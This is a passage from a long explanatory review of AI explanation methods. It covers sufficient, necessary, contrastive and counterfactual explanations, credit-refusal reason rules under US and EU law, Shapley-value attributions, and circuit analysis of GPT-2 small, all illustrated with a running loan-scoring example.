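L_pred is high when the prediction is wrong, L_faith is high when the second run gives a different answer from the first, and L_card is high when the numbers for the features are large. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between these terms. L_card pushes the network towards short explanations. Without it, the network could select every feature, since the full input is always sufficient.

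The developer chooses how to replace the missing features. A fixed value gives the kind of sufficiency that Carter and colleagues use, and random values give probabilistic sufficiency. The developer can also search for the small changes most likely to alter the answer, which brings the result closer to a formal guarantee.

Bassan and colleagues report that on image and language tasks these networks produced short sufficient sets much more efficiently than search methods, with comparable accuracy. Bassan, Gur and colleagues then applied the idea to networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a bank's handling of a loan application. On four sets of company records, their method produced sufficient explanations more often than Anchors did, and much faster. Training the networks to produce explanations did not make their predictions worse and sometimes improved them.

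This approach can explain only a new model trained for the purpose, not an existing one. It also encourages explanations to be sufficient without proving that they are. In the previous section, most of the credit explanations that passed a sampling test failed a verifier's check, so a low training penalty should not count as proof either.

### Sufficient and necessary at once

A short sufficient set can leave out evidence that also supports the decision. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a road accident victim with a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta. Either injury alone would have been fatal, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An explanation that mentions only the head injury is true but omits the other cause.

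*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes scoring a set on both properties and looking for the set, up to a chosen size, with the lowest total:

α · |f(x) − f_S(x)| + (1 − α) · |f_S̄(x) − f_∅(x)|

Here f_S is the model's average output when only the features in S are fixed, f_S̄ is its average when only the features outside S are fixed, and f_∅ is its average when nothing is fixed. The first difference is small if S is enough to reproduce the output. The second is small if fixing only the features outside S barely changes the average output. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each difference counts.

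In the loan example, let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and give both parts equal weight.

| Facts in the explanation | Gap in sufficiency | Gap in necessity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| High income, no past default | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| High income, no past default, steady job | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

High income and no past default guarantee the loan. Without those two facts, the job and the home would still lead to approval 75% of the time, compared with 44% for all applicants. Adding the job to the explanation nearly closes this gap. If an explanation can contain three facts, the combined score selects the high income, the lack of a past default and the job, and leaves out the home because it contributes the least.

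The researchers tested the method on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all, because one large bleed was enough for a positive result. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who assumed that the sufficient set showed all the bleeding could miss some of it.

In another test, a network judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The sufficient set was the mouth. But when the researchers hid the mouth and generated new ones to fit the rest of the face, the new faces still smiled, because the dimples and eyes still showed signs of a smile. The necessary set included the mouth, dimples and eyes. When they hid that set, half of the new faces had no smile, and the network's answer changed.

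The combined sets are usually longer, and the result depends on how one fills in the missing features. Someone also has to choose the weight α, since the mathematics doesn't determine it. The case for including necessity is strong for a bleeding scan, but an applicant who only wants to know what was enough for a loan may not need the third fact.

### When meaningless pixels are enough

The most serious objection to this approach is that what is enough for a model can be meaningless to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. Networks could be at least 99% confident in their answer from, on average, less than 5% of the pixels, which were scattered dots with no recognizable shape.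 On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, about 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence. The pixels were often near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they showed the edge of the plate and the table.

| What was shown | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Full images, to a network called ResNet18 | 95.2% |
| The selected 5% of pixels, to the same type of network | 94.8% |
| A random 5% of pixels, to the same type of network | 10.1% |
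| The selected 5% of pixels, to four people | 19.2% |

Guessing would give 10%. The people saw images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, and they still recognized few of them.

Carter and colleagues tested whether the selected pixels carry real information about the images or only exploit a quirk of the network. With about a thousand pixels to choose from, the search may find an odd combination that happens to raise the network's confidence. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these reached 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of new images, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the photographs, which a network can learn and use.

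The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks. The original network selected the pixels to support its own answer, so their positions may reveal that answer, just as a rationale's selector may signal an answer to the network that receives it. The new networks could have learned partly from those positions. Pixels that were sufficient for one trained network also worked poorly for others. A second ResNet18, trained on the same full images, correctly classified only 26% of the images reduced to those pixels.

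However, the original network still gave a confident answer for an input with no recognizable object. Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should show this, and that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations may persuade people that a model works as intended when it does not. The anchors give a clearer example, in which the explanation is absurd because the model's behavior is absurd. For one photograph of a dog, a question-answering model had the single word "What" as its anchor, and it answered "dog" even when asked what toenail was "paired in this flowchart".

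The meaningless pixels show that the network can reach its answer without the object. In the full photograph, the object may still be a second sufficient cause, like the ruptured aorta. Finding out would require removing the pixels and seeing whether the answer changes. A developer can use the pixels to look for faults in the model or its training data, but somebody who wants to know why a photograph was labelled "bird" learns almost nothing from them.

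Developers can also make such shortcuts less common. Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels in each image during training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but on blurred and otherwise damaged photographs it rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The sufficient subsets also grew, which suggests the network relied on more of the image.

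## Include what made the difference

A person who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, which Miller calls a foil. Researchers who start from this observation want an explanation to cite what separates the actual outcome from the foil and to omit what the two share. Guessing the wrong foil produces a true but useless answer. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton famously said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

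The right answer about the loan also depends on the foil. Suppose the applicant with 8 points asks why the lender refused a neighbor who has a high income and a home, but also a past default and no steady job. The neighbor has 4 points, and the difference is the applicant's clean record and steady job. The high income doesn't explain the difference because both have it. Another neighbor also has 4 points, with a clean record and a steady job but no high income and no home. Compared with that neighbor, the applicant got the loan because of the high income and the home. Both explanations of the approval are correct, and they have no fact in common.

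### How people choose among causes

Even a simple event has more causes than anyone would list. Miller describes the psychologist Hilton's diagram of a fatal car accident. The story takes only a few paragraphs to tell, but the diagram contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. Miller's review gathers the criteria people seem to use to shorten such lists.

The main criterion for choosing what to include is contrast. The philosopher Hesslow argued that we explain differences between things, such as why a spider has eight legs when beetles do not, and that the best explanation picks out the most differences between them. Lipton, another philosopher, proposed a stricter rule that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as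 a fly and a user asks why it isn't a beetle. The fly's six legs are irrelevant because beetles also have six. The program should mention the fly's five eyes, since a beetle has two.

People also favor abnormal causes. Kahneman and Tversky had participants read about a man killed when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, the man had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Each group was more likely than the other to undo the unusual detail in its own version. Other participants, who took the perspective of the teenager's family, more often undid something the teenager had done. Hilton and Slugoski used the same idea to explain why we blame the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and not on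 the oxygen in the air, which was also necessary but is present at every launch.

Girotto and colleagues tested controllability with a story about Mr. Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Four things delayed him, including heavy traffic and his decision to stop at a bar. Whatever the order of events, participants overwhelmingly imagined undoing the stop at the bar. They were less inclined to undo a stop he had little choice about, such as one caused by an asthma attack. McCloy and Byrne then compared voluntary delays and found that people were more likely to undo one they considered inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

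Miller relies more on philosophical argument for necessity and robustness. Lipton imagines a species of beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other would have the same effect. Lipton argues that the temperature is therefore the better explanation, even when we know which mutation a beetle has. Woodward adds that people prefer a robust cause, meaning one that would still have had its effect under somewhat different conditions, such as a third mutation that lengthens the wings at any temperature.

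These criteria can favor different facts about the same loan. Necessity selects nothing for the applicant with 8 points, because no single fact was necessary. Robustness favors the high income. If each of the other facts is true of half of all applicants, as in the earlier example, a high income leads to approval 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a steady job and 50% for a home. But if high incomes are common among this lender's customers and steady jobs are rare, abnormality favors the job. An applicant who wants to know what to protect in future may care most about whichever fact they can control.

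The experiments also need to be interpreted with some caution. Most of them concern accidents and human actions, and "if only" sentences measure what people would undo, which can differ from what they would call the cause. For example, people tend to name the drunk driver as the cause of a crash, but they are more likely to mention the victim's route home when asked how the crash could have been avoided. Miller does cite later experiments that directly test abnormality as a criterion for explanations, and they support it. It is less certain whether people apply the same criteria to a credit model. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) notes that studies of contrastive and selective explanations in AI-assisted decisions have produced inconsistent findings.

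### What would have reversed the loan

The contrastive reasons of the earlier sections are a formal version of a difference-maker. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call them contrastive explanations. For a set of features C, the condition is:

∃z: f(x_C̄ ; z_C) ≠ f(x)

Every feature outside C keeps its actual value, and C must be subset-minimal, so changing only some of its features is never enough.

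The applicant with 8 points has to lose at least 4 points to be refused. No single fact is worth that much, but four pairs of facts are. The table lists these pairs and shows which facts each one shares with the three subset-minimal sufficient sets found earlier.

| Facts lost | Points left | Shared with "income, no default" | Shared with "income, job" | Shared with "no default, job, home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
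| Income, no default | 3 | Both | Income | No default |
| Income, job | 3 | Income | Both | Job |
| Income, home | 4 | Income | Income | Home |
| No default, job | 4 | No default | Job | Both |

No cell is empty, because in every model each contrastive set shares at least one feature with each sufficient set. If two such sets had no feature in common, we could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive set while leaving the whole sufficient set in place. This is impossible, because the sufficient set guarantees the decision.

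Conversely, a set of features that includes at least one member of every contrastive set must be sufficient. Otherwise, changing some features outside it would reverse the decision, and those features would contain a contrastive set with no member in the original set. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the subset-minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal "hitting sets" of the contrastive sets, meaning sets that include at least one feature from each contrastive set but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The contrastive sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. The proof of this relationship, called duality, builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

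Duality can expose a missing explanation. The paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a book. It predicts "read" for a short book that starts a new thread and is by a known author. Ignatiev and colleagues state that "short" and "new thread" form the only subset-minimal sufficient set. If they were right, changing either fact alone would reverse the prediction. But the tree still predicts "read" if the book is a follow-up instead, so there must be another sufficient set. That set is "short" and "known author".

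The search for the smallest sufficient set described earlier relies on the same duality. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), deriving that set from the contrastive sets is NP-hard but often faster than computing it directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of formal methods, notes that researchers also use duality to list all the explanations of a decision.

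The complete lists of sufficient and contrastive sets therefore contain the same information, but a reader who sees only one set learns something different depending on its kind. The applicant who expected a pay cut could not tell from "high income and no past default guaranteed your loan" whether the loan would still be approved after the cut. The four pairs show that it would, because losing the high income reverses the decision only in combination with another loss.

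They do not show which fact mattered most. Miller discusses Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which could in principle do so. If N other things would have to change before a fact became decisive, its responsibility is 1/(N + 1). For someone with only a high income and no past default, each fact is already decisive, so both have a responsibility of 1. For the applicant with 8 points, every fact appears in one of the pairs, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of ½. The measure ranks the home and the income equally, although the home is worth one point and the income three. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiment, teams counted triangles in pictures and then judged how responsible each player was for the result. The measure predicted those judgments better than two simpler measures did, so the equal ranking may match how people assign responsibility better than the points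 do.

### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive set names the features to change but not their new values. A counterfactual explanation gives the values as well, as in "if you earned $1,000 more, you would have got the loan". Most methods search for an altered input x′ that gets the desired outcome and stays as close as possible to the original x. They usually measure closeness in one of two ways:

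proximity = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

sparsity = Σᵢ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ)

Proximity is the sum of the sizes of the changes, each divided by that feature's range so that euros and years are comparable. Sparsity is the number of features changed. Lower is better for both, but they can rank the same options differently. Suppose incomes in a lender's data span €60,000 and loan amounts span €20,000. One applicant could get approval by earning €6,000 more, or by earning €2,000 more and borrowing €1,000 less. The single change has a proximity of 0.10 and the double change about 0.08, so minimizing proximity would favor the double change, while minimizing sparsity would favor the single one.

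*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covers loan applications and online advertising, found that users did not like counterfactuals except after a negative outcome such as a refusal. That makes sense, because a refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual how to get approved, while an approved applicant learns only how they might have been refused.

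A nearby counterfactual may also be impossible. In the points model, somebody with a steady job and a home but a low income and a past default has 3 points. Either a high income or a clean record would be enough for approval, so both counterfactuals involve one change. But the applicant cannot undo a default. Förster, Hühn and colleagues, in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, give the example of an alternative applicant who is a teenager with ten years of full-time work. They address this by minimizing

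α · T_density(x′) + μ · T_distance(x′, x)

The distance term keeps the changes small and few. The density term favors combinations of features that are common in real data, and α and μ set the balance between the two. A developer can also rule out particular changes. Keeping the alternative believable sometimes requires changing more features, for example giving an applicant a steady job along with a higher income.

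### How many changes to list

Developers of counterfactual methods generally assume that fewer changes are better. *FCx* (2026) presents a method that minimizes the number of changed features to make explanations easier to interpret. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, describes suggestions that change few features as preferable because they are "cognitively and operationally simpler".

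Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that the assumption that a good counterfactual changes only a few features rests mostly on intuition, sometimes with a passing reference to the limits of human memory. They surveyed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users and compared only 7% with another method in a user study. Researchers who specified a suitable number of changes disagreed, with some proposing one or two and others between eight and 30. The early studies that found counterfactuals helpful tested only single changes, so they could not show whether more would be better or worse.

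The first direct tests came from a group at the University of Ulm, which varied the number of changes across several studies. Keane and colleagues report that people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), one of these studies, had 164 participants and identified concreteness, coherence and relevance as the decisive qualities. A second change may make an explanation more coherent, as when a higher income comes with a steady job, which could explain the ratings. Miller describes an older experiment with a similar result. People asked why Fred went to a restaurant thought "Fred was hungry" a better explanation than "Fred had money in his pocket", but rated the two together higher still.

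These are ratings, and people may rate an explanation highly without wanting to act on it. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, instead asked 20 people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two ways of getting it. Participants chose the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time and the one with better proximity about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers had selected pairs for which proximity and their own estimate of effort disagreed, so the percentages may not hold for other pairs.

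The participants' comments suggest that they cared more about which changes they would have to make than about how many. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, although the researchers had assumed the opposite. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with about 40 people, and used a series of choices to learn how much each person minded each change. Their final model rules out any option that requires more change than the person would accept, then adds up the changes in each remaining option, weighting each change by how much that person minds it. It correctly predicted 84% of choices.

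*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared sparsity and six other measures with human judgment. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The measures generally correlated weakly with the ratings, the correlations differed between datasets, and combining several measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The study is good evidence that counting changes is a poor substitute for asking people. But with only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it could detect only large effects and could easily have missed a modest preference for shorter or longer explanations.

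Two or three changes is therefore a better-supported default than one, though the evidence comes mainly from one research group. This default reflects what people like to read, and a refused applicant may still prefer one change that they can make.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have to select reasons for every refusal, because Regulation B requires them to give the "principal" ones. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notices giving these reasons are meant to make credit decisions transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination. The CFPB's official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it accepts two methods of choosing them when a scoring system makes the decision. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest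 below an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The choice of average can change the reasons given for a decision. Suppose our lender has had 100 applicants, of whom 20 only just passed, with 5 or 6 points. It now refuses somebody who has none of the four facts and so scores zero on each. The applicant's shortfall on each factor is therefore the comparison group's average score on that factor.

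| Factor | Share of those who just passed | Shortfall | Share of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 2.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| No past default | 75% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Steady job | 45% | 0.9 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Owns a home | 40% | 0.4 | 30% | 0.3 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who just passed, the reasons are the low income and the past default. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, they are the past default and the lack of a steady job. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same either way, and the commentary allows either list. Giving all four reasons would avoid the problem here, but a real scoring system can have many more than four factors.

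The two methods use different foils. One compares the applicant with people who just passed, which answers the question "Why did they get a loan when I didn't?" The other uses all applicants, including those the lender refused, so it mostly shows what is unusual about this applicant. In this example, it ranks a past default first because only 10% of applicants have one.

Neither method looks for a change that would reverse the decision. With a high income and no past default, the applicant would have 5 points and get the loan. A steady job and no past default would give them only 4, so someone who treats the second list as advice could spend years correcting both problems and still be refused.

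Applicants may not learn from the notice which way to change. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender must also disclose a principal factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. American law thus requires lenders to name the factors that counted against an applicant, but not to give a counterfactual.

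The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it accurately described the real one. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in a batch of 67 documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, argued that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025).

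The withdrawal covered only non-binding guidance, so the duty to give principal reasons remains. The bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. One ends the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results alone.

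European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, C-203/22, the Court of Justice suggested that a sufficiently clear explanation could tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Other forms of explanation are also permitted. To follow the court's suggestion, our lender could tell the refused applicant that a high income and a clean record would together have secured the loan.

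Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for judging a person's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organization using the system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act does not define "main elements", just as Regulation B does not define "principal", so lenders under either law need a method for choosing what to include.

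## Include everything the model used

An explanation can be true and still omit what a reader wants to know. Home ownership is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so an auditor might want to know whether our lender takes it into account. "High income and no past default guaranteed the loan" is correct and as short as possible, but it contains nothing about home ownership. Some researchers therefore want an explanation to include every feature that contributed to the decision.

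The person choosing what to omit often can't know which omission will matter. The college that told Lisa only about her grades and exam hid the evidence of its bias, and the sufficient sets for brain scans left out some of the bleeding. Kulesza and colleagues used the music recommender described earlier to test the usual objection that nobody reads a full explanation, or that it only confuses people.

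### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately. To make an explanation less sound, they described a simpler model trained to imitate the recommender's 100 decision trees. To make it less complete, they showed fewer of the 15 similar listeners and left out other information. All 17 participants, divided into four groups, received a full list of the song features the recommender used.

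| Group | Account of how the program chose songs | Similar listeners shown | Program's confidence | Flowchart of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The 100 trees, with four examples | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | The 100 trees, with four examples | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A test of one song feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

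The participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs, and after each one a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. They then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a score out of 10.

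People given the fullest explanations, which were both sound and complete, earned three of the top four scores, and only they correctly described how the program chose songs. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. The two groups with complete explanations named more of the features the program used (5.5 per person, compared with 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not use (4.6, compared with 6.3).

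Some of the extra information made little difference. Only two participants mentioned the program's confidence, once each. Every participant at some point thought the program had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the participants had the full list of features.

The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group whose explanations were complete but unsound, meaning oversimplified. One of them could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. The group correctly judged its explanations to be inaccurate but wrongly thought they were incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues report that very unsound explanations were also more mentally demanding, though they give no separate figures for this. The same group gave the most favorable ratings of benefits against effort, mental demand and frustration,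 which fits poorly with that claim.

Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusually attentive participants could account for a group's lead. No group received an explanation that was low on both soundness and completeness, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. The scoring may have favored the fuller explanations, because people who have read more about a program have more correct things to say about it. Participants also spent up to two hours with a researcher who asked them questions, whereas a loan applicant may only skim a letter.

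The study therefore can't establish that fuller explanations are generally better, but it does show that people without technical training can use a long, accurate one, and that a medium level of detail isn't necessarily a safe compromise. Later experiments test the effect of length more directly.

### Shares that add up to the decision

Attribution is the most common way to cover every feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their attributions on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. To find a feature's Shapley value, we add the features to an empty input one at a time, record how much the output changes when this feature arrives, and average that change over every possible order:

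φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is the set of features already added, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

For the loan, let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let an absent fact earn no points. The four facts can arrive in 24 orders. In each order, the fact that takes the total from below 5 to 5 or more gets the credit. High income comes first, second, third and last in six orders each:

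- If it comes first, the total is only 3, so it gets no credit.
- If it comes second, it gets the credit after a clean record or a steady job, but not after the home. That makes four orders.
- If it comes third, the two facts before it have 3 or 4 points between them, so it gets the credit in all six orders.
- If it comes last, the other three facts have already reached 5 points.

High income therefore gets the credit in 10 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 5/12. The same count gives 1/4 each for the clean record and the job, and 1/12 for the home. The home gets the credit only when it comes third, after the clean record and the job.

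The four shares add up to 1, the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get a share of zero, and that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three properties. Computing the values exactly can require the output for every combination of features, so their Kernel SHAP method estimates them from a sample of combinations.

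The proof leaves open how to value an absent feature, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. We gave absent facts no points, but Lundberg and Lee average the output over the values those facts might have. If each fact is true of half of all applicants, as in the earlier example, the average output is 0.44 before we know anything about this applicant. The shares then add up to only the remaining 0.56, with 0.22 for the income, 0.14 each for the clean record and the job, and 0.06 for the home.

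This averaging method can leave a feature the model used out of the explanation. If every applicant had a clean record, that feature's share would be zero, because learning about it would not change the expected output, even though it would still have added two points to this applicant's score.

The shares also depend on which output we explain. If we explain the applicant's score of 8 instead of the decision, and absent facts earn no points, each fact's share is the number of points it earned (3, 2, 2 and 1).

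### What the shares leave open

Shapley values account for the whole output, but a reader can't always work out from them which facts were enough. If the lender lowers its pass mark from 5 points to 4, a recount of the 24 orders gives the same four shares. But high income and a home, which weren't enough for a loan before the change, now are.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are different kinds of explanation. Its example is a program that gives a movie review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good". Otherwise, it gives 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 for anything else. A review containing both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good", but the Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very".

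The program never reached its rule for "nice", so it is odd to call that word the second most important. But if "good" had been missing, "nice" would have kept the score at 0.7, while "very" would have contributed nothing. Sufficient sets are based on the review as written, while Shapley values average over versions with words missing. It is therefore unclear whether "everything the model used" includes features that would have affected the output only if others had been missing.

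Another of their examples gives a stronger reason to include more than a sufficient set. A program adds up scores for different aspects of a beer. One review describes an "amazing" appearance (1 point), a "good" smell (0.6) and a "bad" taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", since the smell and the taste cancel out. But a drinker who cares mainly about taste would want to know that the review called it bad.

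The Shapley values do include "bad", at −0.23, but they don't show that the smell and the taste cancelled exactly. They also give "taste" only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for "smell", although the program treats the two aspects alike. Camburu and colleagues conclude that neither explanation reflects this decision well.

Attributions can also credit words that had no influence on the original decision. In a third example, a program scores only the smell of a beer, and the review reads "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." The word "peculiar" sets the score, but "tastes" gets a Shapley value twice as large. The program links each opinion to the nearest aspect, and the large value comes from altered reviews in which "tastes" is deleted and the program applies "horrible" to the smell.

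Camburu and colleagues suggest that giving both kinds of explanation may help. In the loan example, the auditor could see from the shares that the home counted a little, and the applicant could see from the sufficient sets that the loan did not depend on it.

### Circuits inside a network

Attributions cover the input, but a network's internal parts also contribute to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how networks compute their answers. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that they consider responsible for particular behaviors. Finding a circuit raises the same problem of selection, because even a small language model has many parts. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. According to *MechRL* (2026), about 32,000 connections link these heads and the network's other main components.

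The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again as the giver of a drink and stop before the recipient's name. The right answer is "Mary", and the network prefers it to "John" in over 99% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work, in roughly three steps:

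1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has occurred twice.
2. A second group uses this signal to turn attention away from John.
3. A third group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

They measure performance by how far the network's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. The average gap is 3.56. To test a circuit, they switch off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The averages retain the information that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice.

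### Three tests for a circuit

Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the average gap when only the parts in brackets are working normally. Wang and colleagues set three tests:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every K ⊆ C

minimality: for every v ∈ C, |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large for some K ⊆ C ∖ {v}

"Faithful", "complete" and "minimal" have narrower meanings here than elsewhere. A faithful circuit performs about as well by itself as the whole network does, which is close to what earlier sections called sufficiency. A complete circuit also responds like the whole network when we remove the same parts from both. In a minimal circuit, every part affects performance, though the effect of some parts may appear only after we remove others.

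We can run the same tests on the loan by treating facts as parts. High income and no past default pass the faithfulness test because they secure the loan by themselves, but they fail the completeness test. Without the income, the explanation has only the clean record's 2 points and the lender refuses, whereas the full application still has 5 points and the lender approves. Only all four facts together pass the completeness test. They also pass the minimality test, although no single fact is necessary, because each makes the difference once we remove some of the others, as the home does once the income is gone.

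The tests conflict because the whole network is always faithful and complete, while minimality is meant to make the circuit smaller. If minimality meant dropping every part the circuit can do without, it would remove the backups that completeness requires. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping any part that matters once other parts are removed. In their example, a network has two identical circuits, and either can produce the answer. One circuit alone is faithful, but only the two together are complete, and the pair is also minimal by this definition.

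GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the main heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The finished circuit alone achieved 87% of the network's performance. Every part passed the test of minimality, though some changed performance by as little as 1%. The circuit did worse on the test of completeness, which requires checking every subset of it. That is impossible for a circuit this size, so the researchers tested a selection. When they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, they found nothing seriously missing from the circuit. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the network differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

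A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to include them. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out more generally that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact network depends on it.

Backups may be less common for other behaviors. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for the concept of animacy from four language models and searched what remained for a replacement. The best replacements recovered less than 0.1% of the behavior. The search could have missed a backup spread over a large part of the network.

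Researchers have also started to look for missing backups automatically. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method that ranks heads by how they behave after the main ones are removed. Adding its top eight heads to an incomplete version of the Mary-and-John circuit made it respond to removals more like the whole network. A large drop in performance after removing a head is not enough to identify it as a backup, because the removal may have disrupted something unrelated.

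Including more parts doesn't always make an explanation harder to read. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things an explanation mentions from the length of its description. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads, but three short steps cover most of what they do. Such a summary is less precise than the full list, but it doesn't have to leave out whole parts of the process.

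### How much of the behavior circuits recover

The 87% is a good result by the field's standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, states that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. The survey gives no source for this range, which is best read as an expert estimate. It adds that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

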